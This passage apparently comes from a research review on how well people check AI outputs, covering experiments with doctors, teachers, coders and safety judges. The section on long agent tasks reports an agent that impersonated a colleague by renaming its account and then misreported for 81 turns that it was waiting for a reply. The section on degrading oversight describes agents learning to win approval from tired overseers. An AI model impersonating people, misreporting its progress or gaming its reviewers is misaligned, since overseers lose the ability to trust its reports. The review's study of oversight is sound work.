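The researchers registered the first trial, *Trust or Verify?*, with the gap between the groups' scores as their measure of automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the ordinary effect of giving people wrong information. A mistaken letter from a respected specialist may also lead a physician to the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

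Separating the two explanations would have required another group that received the same wrong recommendations, in the same words, labelled as coming from a human specialist. Suppose the errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points when labelled as ChatGPT's and by 13 when labelled as a specialist's. Nearly all of the effect would then be due to the wrong information. If the errors labelled as a specialist's lowered scores by only 5 points, the other 9 would be due to the belief that the advice came from a machine. A complete test would also put both labels on correct advice, in case physicians use good advice more when it comes from one source than from the other.

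The physicians in the comparison group had ChatGPT's help on all six vignettes, which may have raised their scores. Some of the 14 points could therefore be a benefit that the other group missed, and only the rest would be harm from the planted errors. A comparison with physicians who had no advice would measure a different effect.

The psychological reason doctors follow wrong advice affects the choice of remedy, though it makes no difference to a misdiagnosed patient or to the correction rate. If doctors follow any plausible advice, warning them about computers addresses the wrong problem, and a colleague's second opinion could mislead them just as easily.

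Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, changed the label in this way in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The proposed grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the student deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the student deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

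When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the figure for colleagues. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the averages were about 1.9 points for colleagues and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

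These results give some support to both sides. The proposed grade was always three points out, and when it was too harsh, the teachers removed roughly half of that error, whichever label they saw. Most of the remaining error was there even when they believed a colleague had proposed the grade, which fits the explanation that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The AI label somewhat increased the remaining error, but only for harsh grades. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the experiment supports.

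If the same pattern held in the benefits office, caseworkers would be slower to correct an unfair refusal when it came from the fraud score than when it came from a colleague, and such refusals can leave claimants unable to pay their rent. But grading is very different from assessing benefit claims, and nobody has shown that the pattern carries over.

It is unclear why the direction of the error mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect for harsh grades to teachers seeing the AI as competent and responsible. But the teachers answered questions about these qualities only after grading, and they rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both versions. The AI label also seemed to matter more among younger and more technologically confident teachers, although the estimates for some subgroups overlap. The people most comfortable with AI may therefore not be its best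 reviewers.

The experiment doesn't measure how often teachers override a correct grade, because the proposed grade was always wrong. Each teacher graded one exercise, in a survey that earned a charity 50 cents, and teachers might take more care if their own student could fail. But the list of correct answers made this task much easier than most marking, and many teachers still left part of the error in place.

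### Doctors who do not use good advice

Reviewers can fail to benefit from good advice as well as be misled by wrong advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of the 50 physicians in their trial access to GPT-4 and left the others with conventional resources. The physicians with access scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored about 90 per cent, 16 points more than the group without access. The physicians with access would have scored about 14 points higher on average if they had submitted the model's own answers.

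One explanation is underreliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians frequently dismissing accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, which would count as false overrides. Another explanation is that the physicians never saw the model's best answers, since a chatbot's reply depends on the question. A rubric score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so f remains unknown for this trial.

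Its result is compatible with that of Qazi and colleagues, because the same doctor may ignore a correct suggestion that conflicts with a first impression and accept a wrong one that agrees with it.

### From vignettes to practice

In ordinary work, the cases where an AI fails may be unusually hard, so a doctor's mistakes on them may not be caused by its advice. When researchers randomly decide who receives a planted error, they can compare similar people on the same cases and attribute differences in their accuracy to the advice. Dratsch's experiment with readers and Qazi's with physicians are therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained professionals, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

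The AI in these experiments was wrong on 30 per cent of the test mammograms, half of the heart sounds and, for one group, half of the vignettes. A good commercial tool should make errors much less often, and because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers could then correct a smaller share of them in practice than in the laboratory.

Other differences could make practice safer than the experiment. A vignette contains only what its author wrote down, but a doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a scan or notice after a few days that the patient has not improved. A mistaken first diagnosis then delays the patient's care, and perhaps causes pain, but may not determine the final treatment. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had no such chance to correct a diagnosis, and their scores measure the quality of an answer at one moment, not harm to patients.

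*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static vignettes or structured tasks. It reports on a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient. This is closer to a real consultation, because the physician must decide what to ask next as well as what to conclude. A wrong suggestion could lead the physician to stop asking about the symptom that would have exposed the error, which is a harm that a vignette can't reveal.

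The correction rate can also depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. Goulas and colleagues used a focus group to design plausible grading mistakes and compared them with mistakes that ChatGPT-4o made on similar exercises. Without such a check, researchers may plant errors that are easier to spot than real ones, or so subtle that no reasonable reviewer would catch them.

One trial with real patients found less sign of doctors simply adopting an AI's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a statistical classifier could not reliably tell them apart. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot had written. But a doctor can write an original note and still miss a problem that the chatbot missed. To measure how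 often doctors corrected the chatbot's errors, the researchers would also have had to establish which of its assessments were wrong.

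## Experiments on people who check chatbots and AI agents

A teacher checking a proposed grade has one number to judge, while someone checking a chatbot's advice may have three paragraphs. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, and may read files, send emails and change records before it reports that it has finished. The reviewer is often the person who asked for the work. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people catch mistakes in these conditions.

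### Why text and long tasks are harder to check

A false sentence from a chatbot usually reads as well as a true one. Human experts sometimes hesitate, qualify their advice or admit that they don't know, and these signs of doubt prompt listeners to question what they hear (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that there is often no single correct answer to check long text or code against. They cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Chatbots can invent citations, as some lawyers have discovered in court, so the presence of citations is a poor sign of accuracy.

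An agent carrying out a long series of actions may also make a mistake well before anyone can see its effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, which would have seemed reasonable to a supervisor checking its status.

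Across 95 failed runs of agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that the error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, but in most of these no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the data, and the sample included only failures, so the figures don't describe agents in general. But they suggest that a reviewer who reads only the final message will often not see where the error began.

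Checking the right parts of an AI system's work takes time. Suppose the benefits office replaces its score with an agent that reads a claimant's documents, emails the employer, updates the record and drafts the decision letter. The letter may be well written even if the agent emailed the wrong employer. To be sure the decision is right, the caseworker has to open the emails, compare the wage record and recalculate the award, which is most of the original job. If a claim takes 20 minutes by hand and a full check takes 17, the caseworker saves three minutes per claim by checking everything, but 19 by spending one minute reading the letter.

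### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting quick answers that are wrong. They could consult a chatbot or ignore it, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

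In the study of 359 people, participants who opened the chat followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. That implies a false override rate of about 7 per cent. The correction rate was at most 20 per cent, because participants who rejected wrong advice may have given a different wrong answer. At those rates, a chatbot that was wrong on fewer than about 27 per cent of the puzzles would do better alone than with these people checking it. But participants may have opened the chat mainly when they were stuck, and reviewers who must check every output might do better.

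PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people opened the chat on more than half the questions. Accuracy was about 46 per cent without the chatbot, 71 per cent when it gave right answers and 31 per cent when it gave wrong ones. Right answers thus raised accuracy by 25 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 15. On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy unless it was wrong more than about 62 per cent of the time. Participants reviewed the chatbot's answers poorly, but most would still have gained from using a reasonably good one.

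Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of intuition and deliberate thought. Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where the person hands over the arithmetic but still does the reasoning. The theory behind the term treats AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues argue in *Before You Think* (2026) that this theory faces significant challenges as currently framed.

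The follow rates hold whether or not the theory is right, but they don't show how carefully people examined the answers. A participant who worked through the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would count as following the advice, just like one who copied the answer without reading it. Skitka had the same difficulty explaining why her students followed a faulty aid's advice.

### Giving up "I don't know"

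Reviewers sometimes have options besides accepting or changing an output. For example, a caseworker who can't tell whether a claim is honest can phone the claimant or pass the file to an investigator, but only if they recognise that they don't know.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose these questions because the chatbot they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

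In the first experiment, people without a chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult one. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The drop was just as clear in the last experiment, in which the chatbot's answer appeared automatically. When no money was at stake in that experiment, people without a chatbot answered "I don't know" or similar 35 per cent of the time and were correct 27 per cent of the time. With the chatbot's answer on screen, those figures fell to 1 and 7 per cent, so the share of wrong answers rose from about 38 to 92 per cent. Because correct answers also became rarer, some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge.

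People who had a chatbot were also more confident in the one experiment where participants rated their confidence. With no money at stake, they averaged 75.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6 for people without a chatbot.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When they could choose whether to consult the chatbot, they did so less often than participants without these incentives. In the last experiment, the incentives raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent and the share of "I don't know" from 1 to 7 per cent, but roughly four in five responses were still wrong. The researchers did not test larger rewards, which might have helped more.

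Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice on the chosen questions was usually wrong. That is true from the researchers' point of view, but participants had little reason to expect such bad advice. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Someone used to a chatbot of that quality might reasonably be about 76 per cent confident in its answer to a question about a film. The experiments show that people will set aside their doubts when given advice whose quality they cannot see. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the advice were usually right.

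The experiments also don't measure how often people reject correct answers (the false override rate), because participants almost never saw a correct answer. A caseworker can also check a file, which is much stronger evidence than a participant's partial memory of a film.

### When the reviewer has an AI assistant

AI developers pay people to judge their models' outputs, and use the judgements to train and test the models. As outputs become longer and more complex, one proposal is to give these people an AI assistant. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Participants judged, for example, whether a plan for a robot was safe, whether a language model was lying and whether an agent was sabotaging its task. At least three people judged each item under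 each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's answer.

Some participants worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short justification. The candidates appeared in random order, with no sign of which one Sonnet ranked highest. In another version, Google's model Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the participant.

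Overall accuracy hardly changed. Committees were right on 62.5 per cent of items unaided, 61.7 per cent with candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with divided questions. The table compares the committees with each model's own answers. Its last two columns show what the correction rate and the false override rate would be if the committee's answer replaced the model's. The final column is calculated from the published results.

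| Committee | Model compared | Committee right, where the model was wrong | Committee wrong, where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% |
| With candidate answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Unaided | Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| With divided questions | Gemini | 21.8% | 10.9% |

In 1,000 items, Sonnet would be wrong on 347. Unaided committees would get 127 of these right, while committees shown candidate answers would get only 71. The committees shown candidate answers would make up most of this difference on the items Sonnet got right, where they would make 107 mistakes instead of 155. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a change of less than one percentage point and miss the loss of 56 corrections, which are the main reason to have a human reviewer if the purpose is to catch the model's mistakes.

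When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, few of the participants who chose from the list picked the right answer. Only 11 per cent did so on the lie-detection items, and 16 per cent on items about which of two replies a person had preferred. Choosing at random would have found it at least a third of the time. Participants didn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they couldn't have been following it. Perhaps the justification for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or the same features of an item misled both the person and the model.

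When questions were split into smaller ones, people often had little left to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so participants mostly reviewed its work.

Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. But Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The assistants could not search the web, while the models used for comparison on those questions could, so participants got advice from a less well-informed version of the model. This may explain part of the loss.

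When judging robot plans, unaided committees recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 per cent for committees with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent for those with divided questions. The assisted committees were better at recognising safe plans. Unaided committees might still be preferable if approving a dangerous plan is much worse than rejecting a harmless one.

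Shi and colleagues warn that all these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Only 11 people judged the robot plans unaided. Corrections fell with both assistants, but the two results are not independent, because both comparisons use the same unaided judgements. If the unaided participants were unusually good at spotting the models' mistakes, both assistants would look harmful. Each method also used a different model, so a difference between methods could be due to either the method or the model.

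The same data offer some encouragement for human review. On 12.7 per cent of all items, Sonnet was wrong and the unaided committee was right. The committees' mistakes also overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other. A person may therefore add more to Sonnet than Gemini would, even if the person is no more accurate than Gemini. If someone could always tell whether to believe the committee or Sonnet, accuracy would rise from 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone to 78.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules for making this choice, but on average these did no better than always using the more accurate of the two.

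### Supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people as they supervised an agent that wrote code. Each person had six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the supplied checks did not detect.

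Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

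In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero.

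In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. In two other cases, they fixed the defect without a test aimed at a particular risk. Overall, participants ran extra checks in 92 per cent of cases but removed the defect in only 39 per cent, so an organisation could not tell how often its staff removed defects by counting how often they tested an agent's code.

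Some participants asked the agent to do part of the checking, such as handling unusual cases or writing the tests. This can work, but the person still has to know what the tests leave out. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same word in both uppercase and lowercase, tested that requirement and saw the code fail.

Beginners fixed about 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill resembles the pattern among radiologists. People who often used AI agents were no better at finding defects than people who seldom did.

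Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. If careful checking takes about twice as long, it could use up much of the time an agent saves.

Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. A visible failure may have made them more careful for a short while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, one correct task may be enough to make people less careful.

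Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in their first three tasks. After the researchers showed them their results, they fixed 51 per cent in the next round. They were about as likely as before to make additional checks, but seem to have chosen better ones. Their confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed.

The result depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in the task about refunds, but only 8 per cent in another task. The tasks were also short, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant for much effort. A professional might take more care with a payment system, but would also have far more code to read. Because the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users of a good agent.

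### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that developers and the organisations that use agents are making people, who already review agents badly, even worse at it.

On their account, an agent produces plans and messages faster than anyone can read them and repeatedly asks for permission to continue, until the user approves requests without paying attention. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the user loses skill through lack of practice. Developers may then count the approvals as successes and use them in training. Later versions of the agent could become better at producing confident summaries that a tired person will approve.

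The coding experiment supports part of this account. Mitchell and colleagues say that users rely on shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, and several of Dissanayake's participants did this. The experiment also supports their warning that a person can take part in a process without overseeing it effectively. But all 36 participants used the agent, so the results do not show whether they would have left fewer defects in code they had written themselves. Any claim that agents degrade people's judgement needs that comparison. The agent also applied its edits without repeatedly asking for approval, so the experiment did not test whether such requests wear people down.

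Shi and colleagues' results bear only indirectly on training models with human judgements. When Sonnet was wrong, 63 per cent of committees were also wrong without help, compared with 79 per cent when given candidate answers. A developer who trained a model on the assisted judgements might therefore reinforce more of the model's mistakes. But nobody in the study trained a model this way, and a committee's wrong answer may have differed from Sonnet's.

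Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that search engine users evaluate results, while agent users have to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The improvement between rounds in the coding experiment suggests that people can adapt, but it came after researchers had told participants which of their solutions had failed. At work, a silent defect may go unnoticed for months, which gives users little chance to learn from it.

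Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records of what an agent did would solve only part of the problem, because explanations can mislead and no screen can fix an excessive workload. They also propose changes to working practices, such as breaks and regular practice without AI. Use of Shi's assistants coincided with a gain of more than 30 points on one task and a loss of 26 on another, which is a good reason to test any such tool on the job it is meant for.

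The claim about lost skill has the least support from these experiments, which tested people over short periods. Frequent users of agents did no worse at catching defects, which is slight evidence against the claim, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not measure how well someone finds mistakes. A direct test would follow two groups of programmers for several months, one supervising agents and the other writing its own code, and compare how well they find the same kinds of planted defects at the beginning and the end.

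## Trials of ways to make review work better

Extra checks often failed to expose a coding agent's silent defects, so reviewers may need other kinds of help. Researchers have tried changing what reviewers see, when they decide and which cases they receive. A useful trial measures how often reviewers override correct outputs as well as how often they correct wrong ones.

### Explaining the answer

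If a system shows how it reached its answer, a reviewer may be able to see where the reasoning went wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test.

The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, because earlier studies had used systems far better than their participants. In one of those studies, people detected fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and about 75 per cent of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87 per cent, so removing the person would have improved accuracy further.

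On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. In general, they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

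Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw explanations were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by experts did not improve it either, although participants rated the AI's help as more useful when it included these explanations. An office that chose a tool because caseworkers liked its explanations could therefore buy one that does not improve their accuracy.

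About three in ten of the people who said they used the highlights reported reading the reviews faster. But a reader who skips from one highlighted phrase to the next may miss an unhighlighted complaint at the end.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies in which 731 people used an AI's suggestion to help them find the exit of a maze. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

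The highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, which people could solve by themselves with moderate effort. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw it followed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Spotting a line that crosses a wall is quicker than finding the exit of a large maze. When the researchers wrote the route as a list ("left, left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions more often than with the highlighted line. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

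In the maze study, every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move, an advantage that explanations often lack elsewhere. A language model explaining a wrong diagnosis may give reasons that all sound plausible. In the skin-disease experiment led from Columbia in 2025, written explanations made lay people less accurate when the AI was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Similarly, in Shi's 2026 experiments, committees shown candidate answers with short justifications corrected fewer of the model's mistakes than unaided committees did.

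These results are consistent with each other if checking an explanation takes physicians less effort than it takes lay people. In the benefits office, a paragraph about undeclared warehouse work would not reduce the checking the caseworker has to do, but a display of the two mismatched dates of birth would take seconds to check.

### Making people think first

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

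In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some participants worked without any AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent. But people without AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

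Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. The rough calculation below, for 100 meals, uses these averages to estimate what happened when the AI was right.

| | Seeing the suggestion immediately | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, where the AI was wrong (25 meals) | 2 | 7 |
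| Right ingredient, where the AI was right (75 meals) | 54 | 50 |
| Total | 56 | 57 |

With forcing, people made about five more corrections and accepted about four fewer good suggestions. The drop in accepted suggestions is small enough to be due to chance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also read the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions. If both differences are real and would stay the same with a better system, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong on fewer than about one meal in five.

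Participants tended to do better on the AI's wrong suggestions with designs they liked and trusted less. Forcing could therefore be hard to keep in a workplace, where staff may find ways around a screen that annoys them. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing when they had to get both the ingredient and its substitute right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best.

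More recent studies of doctors have had mixed results on whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Doing so did not help participants resist wrong advice in the heart-sounds experiment, but Xu's physicians deferred less to the AI when they had already formed a view. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial, published this year by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

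People who commit to an answer before seeing a model's advice can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4). When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 per cent of the time.

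All the physicians decided before seeing the model's answer, so these figures can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it immediately. Overreliance and underreliance can both persist under this procedure.

Forcing reviewers to pause or to assess claims independently also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 90 claims would use 45 minutes of a caseworker's six hours of review. Assessing each claim independently would take much longer, so an office might require it only for refusals, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their home.

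### A warning light for doubtful advice

A behavioural nudge tries to change a decision without restricting anyone's choice. Qazi and colleagues had found that physicians trained in AI still followed wrong advice, so they tested a nudge meant to help such physicians recognise when to be suspicious. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. They had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

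Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light rating each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to base the light on the average confidence of three language models from different developers. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only if confidence was 100 per cent for all three models.

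The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging evidence from a randomised trial, but the interval is wide enough that the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. The result was posted as a preprint in June 2026, and another team needs to repeat it.

The gain in average score does not show how the physicians treated correct recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, they would have scored about 15 points higher on those. If they also rejected some correct recommendations because of a red light, the gain on the cases with errors must have been larger. Advice with a red light can still be more likely right than wrong. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent and the average confidence in a recommendation is 80 per cent. The light would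 be red, but four out of five such recommendations would be right if that confidence is accurate.

The trial also combined two cues, so separating their effects would require one group that saw only the accuracy figure and another that saw only the lights. The accuracy figure might even do harm, as Schlicker's team suspected the one in the heart-sounds experiment did.

It is also unclear whether the lights would work on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers deliberately altered the recommendations, and other models may detect such errors more easily than the ones models make naturally. One of the three models rating ChatGPT-5.1's advice was GPT-5.1. In Shi's data, two models from different companies shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with people. When every model makes the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has an extra reason to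 accept it.

The benefits office could base its light on a simple program instead of a model's confidence. The program would compare the name, date of birth and address on the wage record with those on the claim, and it would fail for different reasons than the fraud score does. It would catch only mismatched records, but a caseworker could confirm its warnings quickly.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

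An organisation can accept the outputs that are probably right and send only the rest to people, whereas a warning light still leaves reviewers with every case to check. This saves time and lets reviewers concentrate on cases where they are more likely to be needed. *READY or Not*, written mostly by researchers at the company Scale AI, sets out a method for finding how many cases people must review to reach a chosen level of reliability.

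The researchers tried it on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an AI agent read a patient's records and answered a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent also stated how confident it was. Any audit below a certain confidence would go to a clinician, and the hospital would accept the others without review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

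reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted audits) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Raising the confidence threshold sends more audits to clinicians. The researchers used half of the cases to find the threshold that required the fewest reviews while meeting the target with a margin of 5 percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half, because it might have suited the first half by chance. An agent passed only if its lower 95 per cent confidence bound was at or above the target.

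Clinicians had to review 29.6 per cent of audits with Claude Sonnet 5 and 39.2 per cent with GPT-5.4 to reach a target of 76 per cent accuracy. Without review, the two models were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, at 72.5 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 72.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence better indicated when it was wrong. Over 1,000 audits, it would need 96 fewer reviews, which would save 16 hours of a clinician's time at ten minutes per review.

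Some agents gave too little information to sort their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and no threshold met the requirement except one that sent everything to review. GLM-5.2 appeared to need review on only 10.9 per cent of audits, but it failed the second test because its estimated reliability of 76.2 per cent was too close to the target.

The researchers assumed, but did not test, that clinicians would correctly answer 90 per cent of the audits sent to them. On that assumption, 1,000 of Sonnet 5's audits would end with about 144 wrong answers. Roughly 114 of these would be confident mistakes that no clinician would see, so the hospital would also need to check a random sample of the accepted audits.

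*READY or Not* also calculates the lowest success rate that clinicians could have on the audits they review for each arrangement to still pass. For Sonnet 5 it is 67.7 per cent, which is harder to reach than it sounds because the clinicians would receive the audits that the agent found hardest. If the agent's overall accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, it was right on only about 46 per cent of the audits it sent for review. Suppose the clinicians corrected 45.5 per cent of its mistakes and changed 17.7 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, as the very experienced readers did in the mammogram experiment. They would then be right on about 62 per cent of the audits they reviewed, and the arrangement would fail.

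Those rates come from a different task, and real clinicians might do better, partly because they would see errors more often. More than half of the audits they received would be wrong, compared with 27.5 per cent of all audits. A hospital could find out only by having clinicians review the selected cases and scoring their answers.

### Planted errors with feedback

Airports have long tested and trained baggage screeners while they work. In a technique called threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying either that the threat they reported was a test or that they missed it. Screeners get regular practice at finding threats they might otherwise never see, and their employer learns how often they miss them.

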